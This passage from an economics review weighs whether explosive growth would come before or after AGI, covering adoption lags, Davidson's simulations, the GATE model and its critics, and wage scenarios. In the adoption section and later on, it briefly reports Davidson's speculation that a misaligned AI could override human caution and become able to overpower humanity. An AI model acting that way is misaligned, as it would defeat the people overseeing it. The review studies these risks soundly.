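Economists often forecast much longer delays, but these are not always adoption lags. Coey cites Jones and Tonetti, who forecast that output will be only 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. That delay comes entirely from tasks that machines can't yet do cheaply, and slow adoption would add to it.

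*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires deployment. The 69 years between the two dates are not a reliable estimate of the adoption lag, because these forecasts are unstable. The previous survey put full automation in 2164, and rewording a question about the same milestone can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

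### Delay and spread

Adoption lags lower peak growth because firms adopt AI at different times, which spreads the gains over more years. If every firm waited exactly five years, growth would follow the same path five years later. Adoption of a new technology typically follows an S-shaped curve, in which a few firms adopt early, many then adopt quickly, and the rest follow slowly.

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) puts such a curve into a model of AI and the economy. If s is the share of tasks AI can do and d is the fraction of those tasks that firms have actually automated, then:

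- share of tasks AI does = s × d
- d = m ÷ (1 + e^(−κ(t − t₀)))

Here m is the highest level adoption reaches, κ (kappa) is the speed of adoption, and t₀ is the year adoption reaches half of m.

Suppose AI suddenly becomes able to do half of all tasks, and firms have already automated 1% of those tasks. With GATE's default elasticity of substitution and workers who can change jobs, complete adoption raises the ceiling on output about 3.1-fold. The table shows how the speed of adoption affects growth during the transition.

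| Years for adoption to rise from 10% to 90% | Years until growth peaks | Peak growth from AI, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 28% |
| 10 | 11 | 13% |
| 20 | 22 | 6% |
| 40 | 45 | 3% |

The economy ends up equally rich in every row, but growth along the way amounts to a historic boom in the first row and something close to an ordinary good decade in the last.

If m stays below 100%, because law or custom reserves some tasks for people, the output ceiling for partial automation still applies after AGI.

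Multiplying s by d probably overstates the harm done by slow firms, though. If one bakery refuses to use AI, its customers can go to another that does, and that bakery grows. But if a law keeps AI out of courtrooms, litigants can't switch to a court that uses it. Slow adoption across a whole type of work therefore matters much more than slow adoption by individual firms.

### How large a gain, over how many years

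The same trade-off applies to any gain in output. The next table shows average growth when gains of different sizes are spread evenly over 10, 35 and 80 years. The last column shows the longest period over which each gain still produces 30% growth a year.

| Total gain in output | Over 10 years | Over 35 years | Over 80 years | Longest spread for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000-fold | 151% | 30% | 12% | 35 years |
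| 100-fold | 58% | 14% | 6% | 18 years |
| Fourfold | 15% | 4% | 1.7% | 5 years |

A forecaster who expects a 10,000-fold gain can still predict explosive growth despite a generation of delays. With a fourfold gain, explosive growth requires nearly all of the gain to arrive within five years, which is inconsistent with almost every account of adoption.

The size of the gain depends on how many tasks stay human and how easily other tasks can substitute for them. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a world in which people will accept only human work for 5% to 10% of tasks. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.7, output still rises between 3,200-fold and 36,000-fold. If 25% of tasks stay human and the elasticity is a third, output rises only eightfold, and growth averages 30% a year only if the whole gain arrives within about eight years.

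Davidson's ten years of deployment could produce growth above or below the explosive threshold, depending on the elasticity. Increasing the share of tasks AI does from 20% to 95% raises the output ceiling about 97-fold with GATE's defaults, or 58% a year over ten years, though factories and power stations would probably limit growth before it got that high. With an elasticity of a third and workers who can't change jobs, the ceiling rises about 2.5-fold, or 9% a year.

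### The slow-deployment objection

Erdil and Besiroglu consider the objection that automation will be too slow for explosive growth. Some tasks may need vastly more computation and data than others, and general-purpose robotics may well be the hardest. AI would then start to affect the economy decades before it could do everything, and even a 10,000-fold gain in output over 80 years would mean growth of only 12% a year. They call this one of the more compelling objections, though they think it is unlikely to be right.

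Their first reply is that such a long delay requires an implausibly large gap between the first noticeable effects of AI and full automation. The largest plausible estimate they know of is about ten orders of magnitude of training computation. Better chips, better algorithms and larger budgets would close even that gap fairly quickly, so they consider 30 to 40 years the slowest plausible transition.

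This leaves little room. In the first table of gains, a 10,000-fold gain averages 36% a year over 30 years but 26% over 40, and a 100-fold gain averages only 17% over 30. The reply also concerns how fast AI learns to do tasks, and firms may take longer to use it. Erdil and Besiroglu concede elsewhere in the paper that the gains could take longer to arrive and that their responses are not decisive.

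The second reply is stronger. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, automating the last ones raises output the most because it removes the remaining bottlenecks. Suppose machines take over 2.5% of the original tasks each year for 40 years, supply 100 times the original quantity of each task they take over, and eventually raise output 100-fold. Growth averages 12% a year over the whole period, but with GATE's default elasticity and workers who stay in their old tasks, it averages about 4% in the first decade, 6% in the second, 10% in the third and 31% in the fourth. Even if the same process took 80 years, growth would pass 30% in the last two years.

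But this result depends on automation keeping a steady pace to the end, while an S-shaped curve slows down just as it reaches the most valuable tasks. If adoption in the 40-year example follows such a curve, taking the same 32 years to rise from 10% to 90%, growth peaks at about 14% and never becomes explosive. The last tasks would be so valuable that firms would have a strong incentive to automate them quickly, and the final slow phase might be shorter than in past cases. But if the last to automate are courts, hospitals and government departments, profit may not influence them much.

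### How long earlier technologies took

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), a commentary on why growth forecasts differ, puts the adoption lag at 40 years for electrification and 20 for computers. Davidson's dates for electrification in Britain and the United States span 70 years. The measured lag evidently depends a great deal on the start and end dates used.

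Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, and that newer technologies spread faster. This lag includes years when the technology was still too crude or too expensive to be worth buying. An AGI forecast already covers those years, so adding 45 years to an AGI date would count them twice.

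Reorganisation explains much of the rest of the lag. A factory that swapped its steam engine for one large electric motor gained little. The bigger gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Factories often didn't do this until their old buildings and equipment wore out.

This also distorts the productivity figures, in a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm moves 10 of its 100 employees from serving customers to redesigning how it works. Its measured productivity falls by about 10%, because the statistics count their wages as a cost but don't count a better-organised firm as output. Two years later, the redesign raises productivity above where it started. Weak productivity in a technology's early years therefore doesn't show whether a large gain will follow.

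World output also depends on how fast the technology spreads between countries. In *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025), countries that import AI close a fraction of their remaining distance to the frontier each year. The fraction depends on their openness to trade and their ability to absorb new technology. A country that closes 10% of the remaining distance each year needs about seven years to get halfway and more than twenty to get 90% of the way.

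Suppose a country producing a quarter of world output starts growing at 30% a year while everyone else stays at 3%. World growth is then only about 10%. It rises as the leader's share of the world economy grows, but after fourteen years it is still only 27%. One country can therefore reach explosive growth more than a decade before the world does.

### Adoption and productivity so far

AI Frontiers reports that AI implementation is below 10% in most sectors, based on US Census Bureau data. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that adoption among American firms has risen from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census question. Both figures can be correct if a few sectors use AI far more than the rest, or the lower one may come from an older survey round.

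If adoption followed an S-shaped curve through the 18% and 22% points towards 100%, half of firms would be using AI about three and a half years after the second survey, and 90% after about nine. The rise from 10% to 90% would take roughly twelve years. These estimates are rough because the four-point change could include a good deal of noise. They also probably overstate how quickly AI will spread across tasks, since a firm that uses AI only to draft emails counts the same as one that has rebuilt its business around it.

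Individual workers have moved faster than their employers. Anthropic's 2025 report on uneven adoption cites a Gallup poll showing that the use of AI at work had nearly doubled in two years. But a worker's gains don't always reach the firm. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites an account of "secret cyborgs", employees who use AI to get far more done and hide it from their managers. If a worker finishes a day's reports by noon and tells no one, she gains a free afternoon and her firm's output doesn't change.

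The gains are not yet obvious in broader measures either. AI Frontiers finds no clear change in patents per researcher in the United States, and no narrowing of the wage gaps between occupations, which it would expect if AI were taking over skilled work across the economy. It concludes that the evidence favours the sceptics for now. It adds that forecasts of explosive growth concern later years, and suggests watching whether AI use spreads from technology and finance into regulated, labour-intensive sectors such as health care.

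These data are some evidence of how quickly people adopt AI, but very little evidence of how large the gain will eventually be. They cover AI that still needs people to supervise it and fit it into their work, whereas AGI forecasts are about AI that might not.

### Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

Unlike electricity, AI may be able to help with its own adoption. AI Frontiers suggests that it could automate compliance work and speed up regulatory approvals. Davidson imagines superhuman AI using honest arguments to persuade regulators to allow its wider use so that it can cure diseases.

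The better argument is that AGI would require much less reorganisation than partial automation does. Davidson points out that it is hard to automate 20% of a job, because the tasks are interconnected and workplaces are set up for one person with the full context to do them all. Firms have usually needed decades to separate the tasks. An AI system that could do the whole job could take over the existing role much as a new employee does. The lag might then be long for today's AI and short for AGI. If AI improved quickly enough, many firms would skip partial automation and wait for systems that could take over entire jobs. Output would then grow slowly before AGI and jump soon after it.

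AI companies might also delay releasing their systems. Davidson thinks a leading laboratory may prefer to spend its computing power on improving its systems until the gains run out, and then release far more capable AI all at once. He also raises the possibility that if AI is not aligned with human aims, people's caution would limit its effects only until it could override them, and its impact could then come very suddenly.

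AI can't remove every cause of delay by working faster. In health care, which makes up about 10% of GDP in advanced economies, AI Frontiers lists several steps before a hospital can use an accurate image-reading system. Regulators must approve the device, insurers must agree to pay for its use, credentialing boards must accept it, and courts must decide who is liable when it misses a tumour. AI can fill in the forms in seconds, but a committee may still meet only once a quarter. Goldman Sachs expects AI to add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade, which would raise productivity by about 16% in total. The OECD expects barely more than 0.5 points a year, or about 5% over the decade. AI Frontiers attributes the difference to how much each expects institutions to slow adoption.

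Liability also keeps people checking AI's work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that growth models wrongly assume automated work turns into value without friction, when the real limit is the cost of having people verify it. If a lawyer takes four hours to write a contract and one hour to check one written by AI, she can produce at most four times as many contracts, however cheap the AI becomes. Better AI reduces the cost of checking only if clients, insurers and courts accept unchecked work.

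Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation could delay AI's effects, but they think it unlikely to hold growth near its historical rate for several decades. The gains from AI would be so large that governments would struggle to forgo them, and cheaper training would make bans harder to enforce. They expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect, more than the regulation of nuclear power. They cite England's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers defeated the bans for decades, and the government repealed them in the 1840s.

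The example is better evidence about restrictions at borders than about rules within professions. England was trying to stop foreigners from using machines that they badly wanted. A rule that a doctor must sign every diagnosis has the support of doctors, and often of patients, and can't be evaded by smuggling. A country with such rules might still come under pressure to drop them if its neighbours dropped theirs and visibly got richer, but that would take time too.

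## Whether growth accelerates before or after AGI

In the two most detailed models linking AI investment to world output, growth becomes explosive two or three years before AGI. Neither model includes an adoption lag, so a forecaster who expects firms to take longer than two or three years to deploy AI would put AGI first. Several other assumptions affect the order nearly as much.

### Davidson's simulations

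The table shows median results from Davidson's 10,000 simulations for the years before AI can readily automate every cognitive task. The growth column gives yearly rates, converted from his doubling times for world output.

| Years before full automation of cognitive tasks | World output doubles every | Growth per year | AI hardware per dollar doubles every | AI software doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
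| 10 | 21.1 years | 3% | 3.1 years | 2.9 years |
| 5 | 8.4 years | 9% | 2.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 2 | 2.4 years | 33% | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 1 | 0.7 years | 170% | 0.3 years | 0.2 years |

The same doubling times appear in the slides for a talk on the model, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* Growth passes 30% a little over two years before full automation, so the implied gap is about minus two years. On a smooth path through these points, the world economy roughly quadruples over the nine years ending one year before AGI.

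No single simulation has to follow this path, because Davidson took the median of each quantity separately. Across simulations, the median time to go from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks is 2.9 years, but the 10th percentile is 0.8 years and the 90th is 12.5.

Growth rises so early because automating even part of the work greatly raises output. In a simplified version of the model without capital, automating half of all tasks doubles output if AI only keeps up with the people who move to the other half, and raises it 8-fold if AI workers are unlimited. Automating a fifth of tasks raises output 1.25-fold to 2-fold, and automating three-quarters raises it 4-fold to 64-fold.

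If automation rose steadily from 20% to 100% of tasks in 2.9 years, AI would be doing three-quarters of tasks after two years. Even on the lowest figures, output would more than triple in that time, growing about 80% a year. But more than half the workforce would also have to change tasks in those two years, and Davidson acknowledges that the model ignores any delay in moving people to new work.

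In the full model, output is also limited by machines and buildings, which do some tasks that neither people nor AI can do. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGI with no additional machines or buildings would still raise world output about sixfold, equal to nearly seven years of 30% growth. In the model, AI speeds up research only in AI hardware and software, so the growth before AGI comes from automating production and from cheaper, more numerous AI workers.

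### How the inputs have moved since 2023

The simulations date from June 2023, and investment and software have since moved faster than Davidson assumed. He took the largest training run at that time to be about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. *GATE* puts the largest at the start of 2025 at 5 × 10²⁵, about 17 times more. He also assumed that world spending on AI chips would double about every three years after investors "woke up" to AI's potential. In the model, this happens when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. The capital spending of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon was on course to rise by 77% in 2026, according to the Tom's Hardware figures, though not all of that is for AI. Either AI has already passed the 6% mark or investors reacted sooner than they do in the model.

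For software, Davidson assumed that the algorithms for training AGI had been doubling in efficiency every 2.5 years, which he called conservative. A 2026 paper he co-wrote cited evidence that the computation needed for a given performance falls by two-thirds each year, which implies a doubling every eight months. He estimated that a more aggressive assumption would bring AGI forward by two to five years and speed up the crossing from 20% to 100%.

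These changes probably affect the date of AGI more than the order of events, since faster progress brings both the growth and AGI forward. But they shorten the warning before AGI. A forecaster who combined AGI in January 2032 with the median path would have to expect world growth of about 9% a year by January 2027, about three times the recent rate. That growth forecast is not credible, but applying the median path to such an early date is also a crude use of the table. The simulations with lower compute requirements fit a date as early as 2032 better, and their median crossing takes only 1.7 years, so more of the acceleration would come shortly before AGI.

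### GATE from start to finish

With GATE's default settings, growth exceeds 20% a year once AI can perform 30% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho report that growth reaches 30% a year once AI can perform 50–70% of tasks.

Most of this comes from the automation function. The default gap is about six powers of ten, so each tenfold increase in effective compute automates about another 15% of tasks. If a tenfold increase takes a year, AI goes from 30% of tasks to 45% in that year, and the ceiling on output rises by about 49% if displaced workers can move to other tasks and 27% if they can't. At the same pace, growth reaches the 20% threshold about 4.6 years before full automation and the 30% threshold between 2 and 3.3 years before. The range for the 30% threshold is close to Davidson's figure, although the two models use different definitions of full automation.

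GATE's three optional assumptions that slow growth (the R&D wedge, the planner's doubt about full automation and workers' inability to change tasks) remove most of this lead. With all three, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, which Potlogea and Ho compare with the best years of the East Asian economies in the twentieth century. Growth becomes explosive only around full automation, so the implied gap between the two is roughly zero, not counting any adoption lag.

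That result falls where the model is least reliable. The GATE FAQ warns that the model will probably make poor predictions near and after full automation. In the model, training is useful mainly because it lets AI do more of the existing tasks, so training compute falls to zero once all of them are automated. In reality, developers might keep training systems to do work that no human can do.

The software also finds the planner's choices by trial and improvement, in one-year time steps, and sometimes settles on a poor answer. Epoch AI advises users who get a surprising result to change the inputs slightly and check whether the result changes a lot. A difference of a few months between explosive growth and full automation in GATE is therefore not meaningful.

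### The reviews of GATE

The economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) thought GATE's growth was too fast. In their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, they gave its default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 about a one in a thousand chance, and reading the paper hardly changed their minds. GATE's own designers also reject that forecast. Benzell, who had commented on an early version, tried the most pessimistic settings the website allowed, and world growth still reached 10% by 2030. He objected that a planning tool should allow for a future without a takeoff.

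He also roughly estimated that if a quarter of all work can be done remotely, and so automated without new physical equipment, AI would have to take over that entire quarter by 2027 to produce growth of 20% or more. With GATE's elasticity, making a quarter of tasks free within one year would raise output by 33% to 61%, so his conclusion is a little too strong under the model's own assumptions. With an elasticity of a third and workers who can't move, output would rise by only about 10%, and his objection would hold easily.

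Andrey Fradkin objected to treating the share of tasks automated as a measure of value. Software now writes the transcript of his podcast with Benzell, but without it they probably wouldn't have a transcript. Counting that as an automated task makes AI look more productive than it is. If much early automation is like this, growth will begin to rise later than GATE predicts. Benzell and Fradkin also noted that GATE could underestimate growth because it leaves out gains from using AI to run existing machines better, for instance by deciding when to heat a warehouse.

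The economist Ben Golub was more favourable. In a review published by Epoch AI, he called the model an impressive achievement and recommended publication, but he doubted that a single fixed elasticity could describe how human work and AI combine. He argued that AI that does routine tasks makes experienced staff more valuable, while later AI might supervise or replace them. If the elasticity changes over time or differs widely between parts of the economy, many of the model's qualitative results might not hold. The early acceleration might not hold if the last tasks turned out to be harder to substitute for than the first.

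Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, found GATE's 95th-percentile scenario much less aggressive than his own median expectation. He said the model's assumptions about research effectively ignored AI that is faster or better than people, including its possible effect on how quickly chip factories are built. He spent about three hours on his review and skimmed parts of the paper, but his objection about superhuman AI matches the warning in the FAQ. If he is right, AGI arrives sooner than in GATE, and output has less time to respond beforehand.

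Potlogea and Ho treat criticism from both directions as a reason for moderate confidence. That is reasonable up to a point, but errors in opposite directions may not cancel, especially when the question is which of two events comes first. Epoch AI (2025) says in its impact report that GATE still needs calibration with real-world data before its predictions are realistic.

### When AGI would come first

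The bottleneck argument is the best known, and by itself it doesn't reverse the order. Suppose the automated share rises in a straight line to 100% and AI supplies unlimited work on the tasks it has automated. With t years left and an elasticity of substitution σ, the ceiling on output then grows at a rate of:

- 0.65 ÷ (t × (1 − σ)), if displaced workers move to other tasks
- 0.65 × σ ÷ (t × (1 − σ)), if they cannot

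The 0.65 is the weight of labour in GATE's production function. These formulas use continuous growth rates, so growth of 30% a year corresponds to about 0.26. The table shows how long before full automation the ceiling reaches that rate.

| Elasticity between tasks | Workers move | Workers cannot move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61 (GATE's default) | 6.3 years | 3.8 years |
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti's value) | 3.5 years | 1.1 years |

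These figures are the same whether the transition takes ten years or fifty. Replacing GATE's elasticity and mobile workers with the strongest bottlenecks in the table shortens the lead by about five years, but explosive growth still comes slightly before AGI. Actual output lags behind the ceiling, though, because the economy needs new machines and factories to use the extra labour. If the lead is only 1.1 years and a chip plant takes two years to build, the construction time is enough to put AGI first.

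Defining AGI to exclude physical work changes the result much more. GATE includes physical tasks in full automation, so the objection is to using a date for cognitive AGI as its input. Suppose again that cognitive tasks are 70% of the value of work, and that AI goes from automating a fifth of them to automating all of them in 2.9 years. With an elasticity of 0.3 and workers who can't move, growth reaches about 20% on the day of AGI and then drops to about 3%. If robots take another ten years to learn the remaining tasks at a steady pace, growth passes 30% about nine years after AGI. With GATE's elasticity and mobile workers, cognitive automation alone pushes the ceiling's growth past 30% before AGI, and robots hardly affect which comes first.

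Benzell thinks the physical side is the least considered part of GATE. Full automation means replacing most of today's equipment with a different kind, which Fradkin compares to the slow electrification of the car fleet.

Both models also leave out the adoption lag. If growth can't turn explosive until firms have actually automated 20% of tasks, AGI always comes first when the lag is longer than the time AI takes to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do all of them. On Davidson's percentiles, a lag of 0.8 years would reverse the order in at least 10% of simulations, 2.9 years in at least half, and 7.6 years in at least 80%. Davidson expects deployment to take about ten years, so explosive growth would probably come after AGI. If firms had automated 20% of tasks one year before AGI and the share then rose steadily, annual growth would pass 30% between three and nine years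 after AGI, depending on the bottlenecks.

Davidson similarly thinks AI could become able to overpower humanity before it adds $10 trillion a year to world output, even though the two events occur in the opposite order in his model.

Secrecy has the same effect as a lag, but companies choose it, and GATE can't represent it. If a laboratory held back everything from the 20% mark until AGI, output would start to respond only when AGI arrived, and the two-year lead would disappear. The laboratory might wait longer, until its AI was far beyond human ability, which Davidson expects to happen less than a year after AGI. The gap between AGI and faster growth would then be a year or more, plus the time to deploy the system.

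A company would struggle to fund years of secrecy. In the 2023 model, spending on the largest training run can rise to about 1% of world output, which is currently over $1 trillion a year, and few investors would provide that much without seeing sales. Secrecy is more plausible if AGI needs far less compute. A company might also sell a weaker version of its system and keep the best version for its own research. Some output growth would then come before AGI, but not enough to count as explosive.

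Both models assume that AI's abilities improve smoothly as compute and algorithms improve. Davidson assigns a probability of about 6% to a large jump near human level, meaning more than ten years of progress at earlier rates arriving at once. If AI jumped from being able to do less than 20% of tasks to all of them, no period of partial automation would raise growth beforehand. Instead of accelerating two years before AGI, growth would accelerate after it, once firms had deployed the AI and built equipment. A very fast rise from 20% to 100% of tasks would have nearly the same effect. In the most aggressive case in *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, AI needs only ten times more effective compute for that rise, and gets it in six months.

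### Gains that GDP does not count

Growth in living standards could accelerate before AGI even if growth in measured output accelerated only afterward, or never. *GATE* treats everything people consume as a single good and ignores leisure. Trammell's example of food and string quartets showed how new goods could hold measured growth down, perhaps permanently. Measured output also leaves out leisure. If AI halved the hours needed to produce everything and people chose to work half as long, output would not change, though nearly everyone would be better off.

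Statisticians also often miss improvements in quality. Benzell argues that growth could reach 20% in a year by 2027 only if digital services got about 80% better and GDP statistics captured the improvement, which he doubts they would. If those services made up a quarter of the economy, the improvement would add 20 percentage points to growth. If statisticians recorded only a quarter of the improvement, it would add 5 points to reported growth.

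The effect of mismeasurement on the gap depends on how quickly growth is accelerating. If the statistics miss half of all growth above 3% a year, they show 30% only when true growth is 57%. On Davidson's median path, that delays the date when measured growth reaches 30% by about seven months, too little to reverse the order. But if the growth rate rises by only a tenth of its value each year, the delay is nearly seven years. Mismeasurement therefore matters most in the slow scenarios, where explosive growth is already more likely to come after AGI.

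### What would show the order

On Davidson's median path, world growth reaches 5% a year about eight years before AGI and 30% about two years before. Several years of 5–10% world growth while people still did most of the work would be strong evidence that growth was accelerating before AGI. When GATE includes frictions that slow growth, a similar acceleration occurs while AI can do only 40% of tasks.

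The clearest evidence that AGI will come before growth accelerates would be AI that employers could place in ordinary jobs with little reorganisation, while world growth stayed near 3%. Benchmark scores are poor evidence that AI can fill such jobs, because they leave out the judgement and context that a whole job requires. A better test is to compare what AI adds to output with what it could add. By Davidson's figure of $500 billion a year for each 1% of cognitive tasks, AI that can do 20% of them could add $10 trillion a year. If it adds only $1 trillion, firms are using about a tenth of its potential. If that fraction stays low as AI improves, slow adoption is limiting growth and AGI will probably come first.

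The pace of AI research is also evidence about whether growth accelerates before or after AGI. In Davidson's simulations, hardware, software and world output all speed up together. If AI research sped up sharply and output did not, the likely causes would be slow adoption, secrecy or abilities too narrow to help the wider economy. Current growth rates are a poor guide to when AGI will arrive. Recent evidence suggests that software is doubling about every eight months, already faster than in the median simulation two years before AGI, while world output is growing at the rate simulated for ten years before AGI. Much of that mismatch comes from Davidson's conservative software assumption in 2023, so changes in the rates are more informative than their levels.

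Physical measures can help when GDP figures are in doubt. Statisticians can count electricity generated, floor space built or robots installed without judging how much a service has improved. If those quantities grew at 20% a year while GDP grew at 5%, GDP would be leaving out much of a real boom. If they grew slowly while people reported great improvements in software and medicine, the gains would be real but might never show up as explosive growth.

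Economists may only be able to tell afterwards whether growth accelerated before or after AGI. World output figures are annual, and statisticians revise them for years. In a tenth of Davidson's simulations, AI goes from a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them in less than ten months, so this whole transition could happen between one year's growth figure and the next.

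## Scenarios that fix an AGI date and derive output and wages

Most of the models so far derive only output, but Korinek and Suh also derive wages on the way to AGI. The AGI date is an input to their model, so their results are not evidence of when AGI will arrive. In *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), a set of slides from the Joint Vienna Institute, Korinek roughly estimates that these scenarios are more than 10% likely, based on his own judgement rather than the model.

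### Why wages can fall before AGI

Suppose a workshop has three machines and one worker, and each machine does any task it can do as fast as the worker does. Making the product requires many small tasks in roughly equal amounts. If all four did equal shares of the work, the machines would do 75% of the tasks and the worker 25%.

If the machines can do only half the tasks, all three work on that half and the worker does the other half alone. She is the bottleneck, so an extra hour of her time is worth much more than an extra hour of machine time. If the machines can do 90% of the tasks, three are too few to do all that work. The worker does the remaining 10% and spends the rest of her day on tasks a machine could do equally well. Her time is then worth the same as a machine's, and competition pushes her wage down to the rental price of a machine.

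In general, labour stays scarce as long as:

- f < K ÷ (K + L)

Here f is the share of tasks machines can do, L is the number of workers, and K is the amount of capital, measured in units that each do the work of one person. With three units of capital per worker, the turning point is f = 75%.

The elasticity of substitution doesn't affect the point at which wages turn, but it does affect their path to that point. Korinek and Suh set it at 0.5 in their simulations. The next table uses that value, holds machines at three per worker, and shows output and wages relative to an economy with no machines.

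| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Earnings of one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 25% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 3.6 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Automation has two opposing effects on the wage. When a machine takes over a task, the worker has more time for the others, which raises output and her wage. But she also spends her hours on fewer tasks, which makes each extra hour less valuable. In this example, the first effect is stronger until machines can do half the tasks.

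Automating the last quarter of the tasks adds nothing to output, because all the machines are already busy. AGI would therefore have no immediate effect on this economy, but it would later allow growth through adding machines alone.

Wages can fall much more steeply if tasks are harder to substitute for one another. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.2 and ten units of capital per worker, the wage falls by about 85% as the share of tasks automated rises from 83% to 91%. Wages in such an economy would rise strongly for years and then fall with very little warning.

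The 75% is hard to translate into a statement about the real economy, because nobody counts capital in units that match a worker. By GATE's figures, the world has about $125,000 of capital per worker. If all of it could become machine workers costing $30,000 each, the turn would come at about 81%. At $100,000 each, it would come at 56%. Much existing capital is buildings and roads, which can't do anyone's job, so these figures show only that the turning point depends heavily on the price of a machine worker.

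### The race between automation and capital

Adding machines delays the point at which labour stops being scarce. When machines can do 90% of tasks, labour stays scarce only if the economy has more than nine units of capital per worker. At 99%, it needs more than 99 units. At 100%, no amount is enough, so wages end up equal to the return on capital in every scenario that reaches AGI, however much people save.

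Korinek and Suh begin their simulations with machines able to do 60.8% of tasks and 4.6 units of capital per worker. If capital stayed at that level, wages would peak when about 58% of tasks were automated, so further automation lowers wages from the start unless capital grows quickly enough. Their equations imply that, to keep wages level at the start, capital has to grow by about 0.4% a year in the business-as-usual scenario, 1.9% if AGI is twenty years away, and 7.5% if it is five years away.

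If some tasks always remain, the race can go on indefinitely. With the paper's parameters, it has three possible outcomes:

- If machines take over up to 9% of the remaining tasks each year, long-run wages grow at twice that rate. At 1% a year, wages grow by 2%.
- Between 9% and 18%, faster automation means slower wage growth, because the economy can't build machines fast enough. At 15% a year, wages grow by 6%.
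- Above 18%, wages fall to the return on capital and stay there.

Jones and Tonetti estimated that automation in the American private sector has historically proceeded at 1.7% a year, well inside the first range. In this model, automation could run at five times that pace and wages would still rise as fast as output.

### The four scenarios

| Scenario | Distribution of tasks | Growth of output | Wages |
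|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | No upper limit on difficulty; machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks a year | About 2% a year | Rise by about 2% a year indefinitely |
| AGI in 20 years | Upper limit, which machines reach in year 20 | Settles at 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI in 5 years | Upper limit, which machines reach in year 5 | Settles at 18% a year | Collapse around year 3 |
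| Burst, then long tail | A large block falls within a few years; the rest has no upper limit | Surges, then slows towards 2% a year | Collapse early, recover from about year 9 |

The AGI date has no effect on the final growth rate, which is about nine times the business-as-usual rate in both AGI scenarios. Once labour has lost its scarcity, the growth rate depends on how much a unit of capital produces in a year (50% of its own value), how much of it wears out (10%) and how patient households are. Impatience takes off another 4 points, and households' wish to spread their consumption evenly over time halves what is left:

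- (50% − 10% − 4%) ÷ 2 = 18%

Households save 56% of output in the long run. With that saving rate, the accumulation formula used earlier for a fully automated economy gives the same 18%. Bringing AGI forward by fifteen years makes the acceleration earlier but not stronger.

At 18% a year, output doubles about every four years, but growth never reaches the 30% threshold, so the implied gap between AGI and explosive growth is undefined. That result depends heavily on the first number in the formula, which is how much a unit of capital produces each year. If it produced a third of its value, as in the earlier examples with a capital-output ratio of 3, growth would settle just below 10%. For growth to reach 30%, it would have to produce about 74% of its value. The paper's 18% therefore follows from assuming quite productive capital, and readers shouldn't treat it as a prediction about AGI.

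When wages peak depends on saving. In the twenty-year scenario, a steady saving rate of 35% of output reproduces the slight early rise in wages that Korinek and Suh report. Under the model's equations, wages then peak in year 7 or 8, about 14% above their starting level, and fall to their floor, the return on capital, around year 17. At 45% saving, they peak much higher, in year 12, and reach the floor in year 18 or 19. In the five-year scenario with 35% saving, wages fall from the start and reach the floor shortly after year 3. In most of these cases, labor therefore stops being scarce two or three years before AGI, although wages may peak more than a decade before it.

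The wage floor is about 64% below the starting wage. Output is several times higher by the time wages reach it, so workers' share of income falls even further than wages do. In the twenty-year scenario with 35% saving, that share falls from 66% at the start to about 6% when wages reach the floor. Ten more years of growth at 18% would reduce it to about 1%.

The burst scenario never reaches AGI, but its early years look much like those of the five-year scenario. Machines take over many tasks so quickly that capital can't keep up, and wages collapse. After about nine years, the economy has built enough machines that people are scarce again in the tasks only they can do, and wages start growing. Korinek notes in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that wages can fall if automation is too fast, even if it never becomes complete. A collapse in wages would therefore be weak evidence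 that AGI was close.

Korinek and Suh add a reason why such a burst might lower wages gradually. Some capital, such as AI chips, suits only one kind of task. When AI suddenly becomes able to do a large block of work, there are not yet enough chips to do it, so people keep doing it too. Wages fall as chips replace workers, then rise again once chips have taken over the whole block and people have moved to other work.

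### Land, automated research and protected jobs

These results change easily when the model is extended. The first extension adds an input that nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals, and gives it 10% of income. Wages then collapse even in the business-as-usual scenario, where people always have work that machines can't do. They peak after about ten years, and labour loses its scarcity after about 25. With a fixed amount of land, each new machine earns less than the last, so people eventually stop adding machines, while automation continues and outpaces the growth in their number. Output also stops growing, but only because this version of the model leaves out improvements in technology.

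The second extension adds research, which machines can also do. Growth then accelerates without limit once:

- share of research automated ÷ (share of production still done by people × β) > 1

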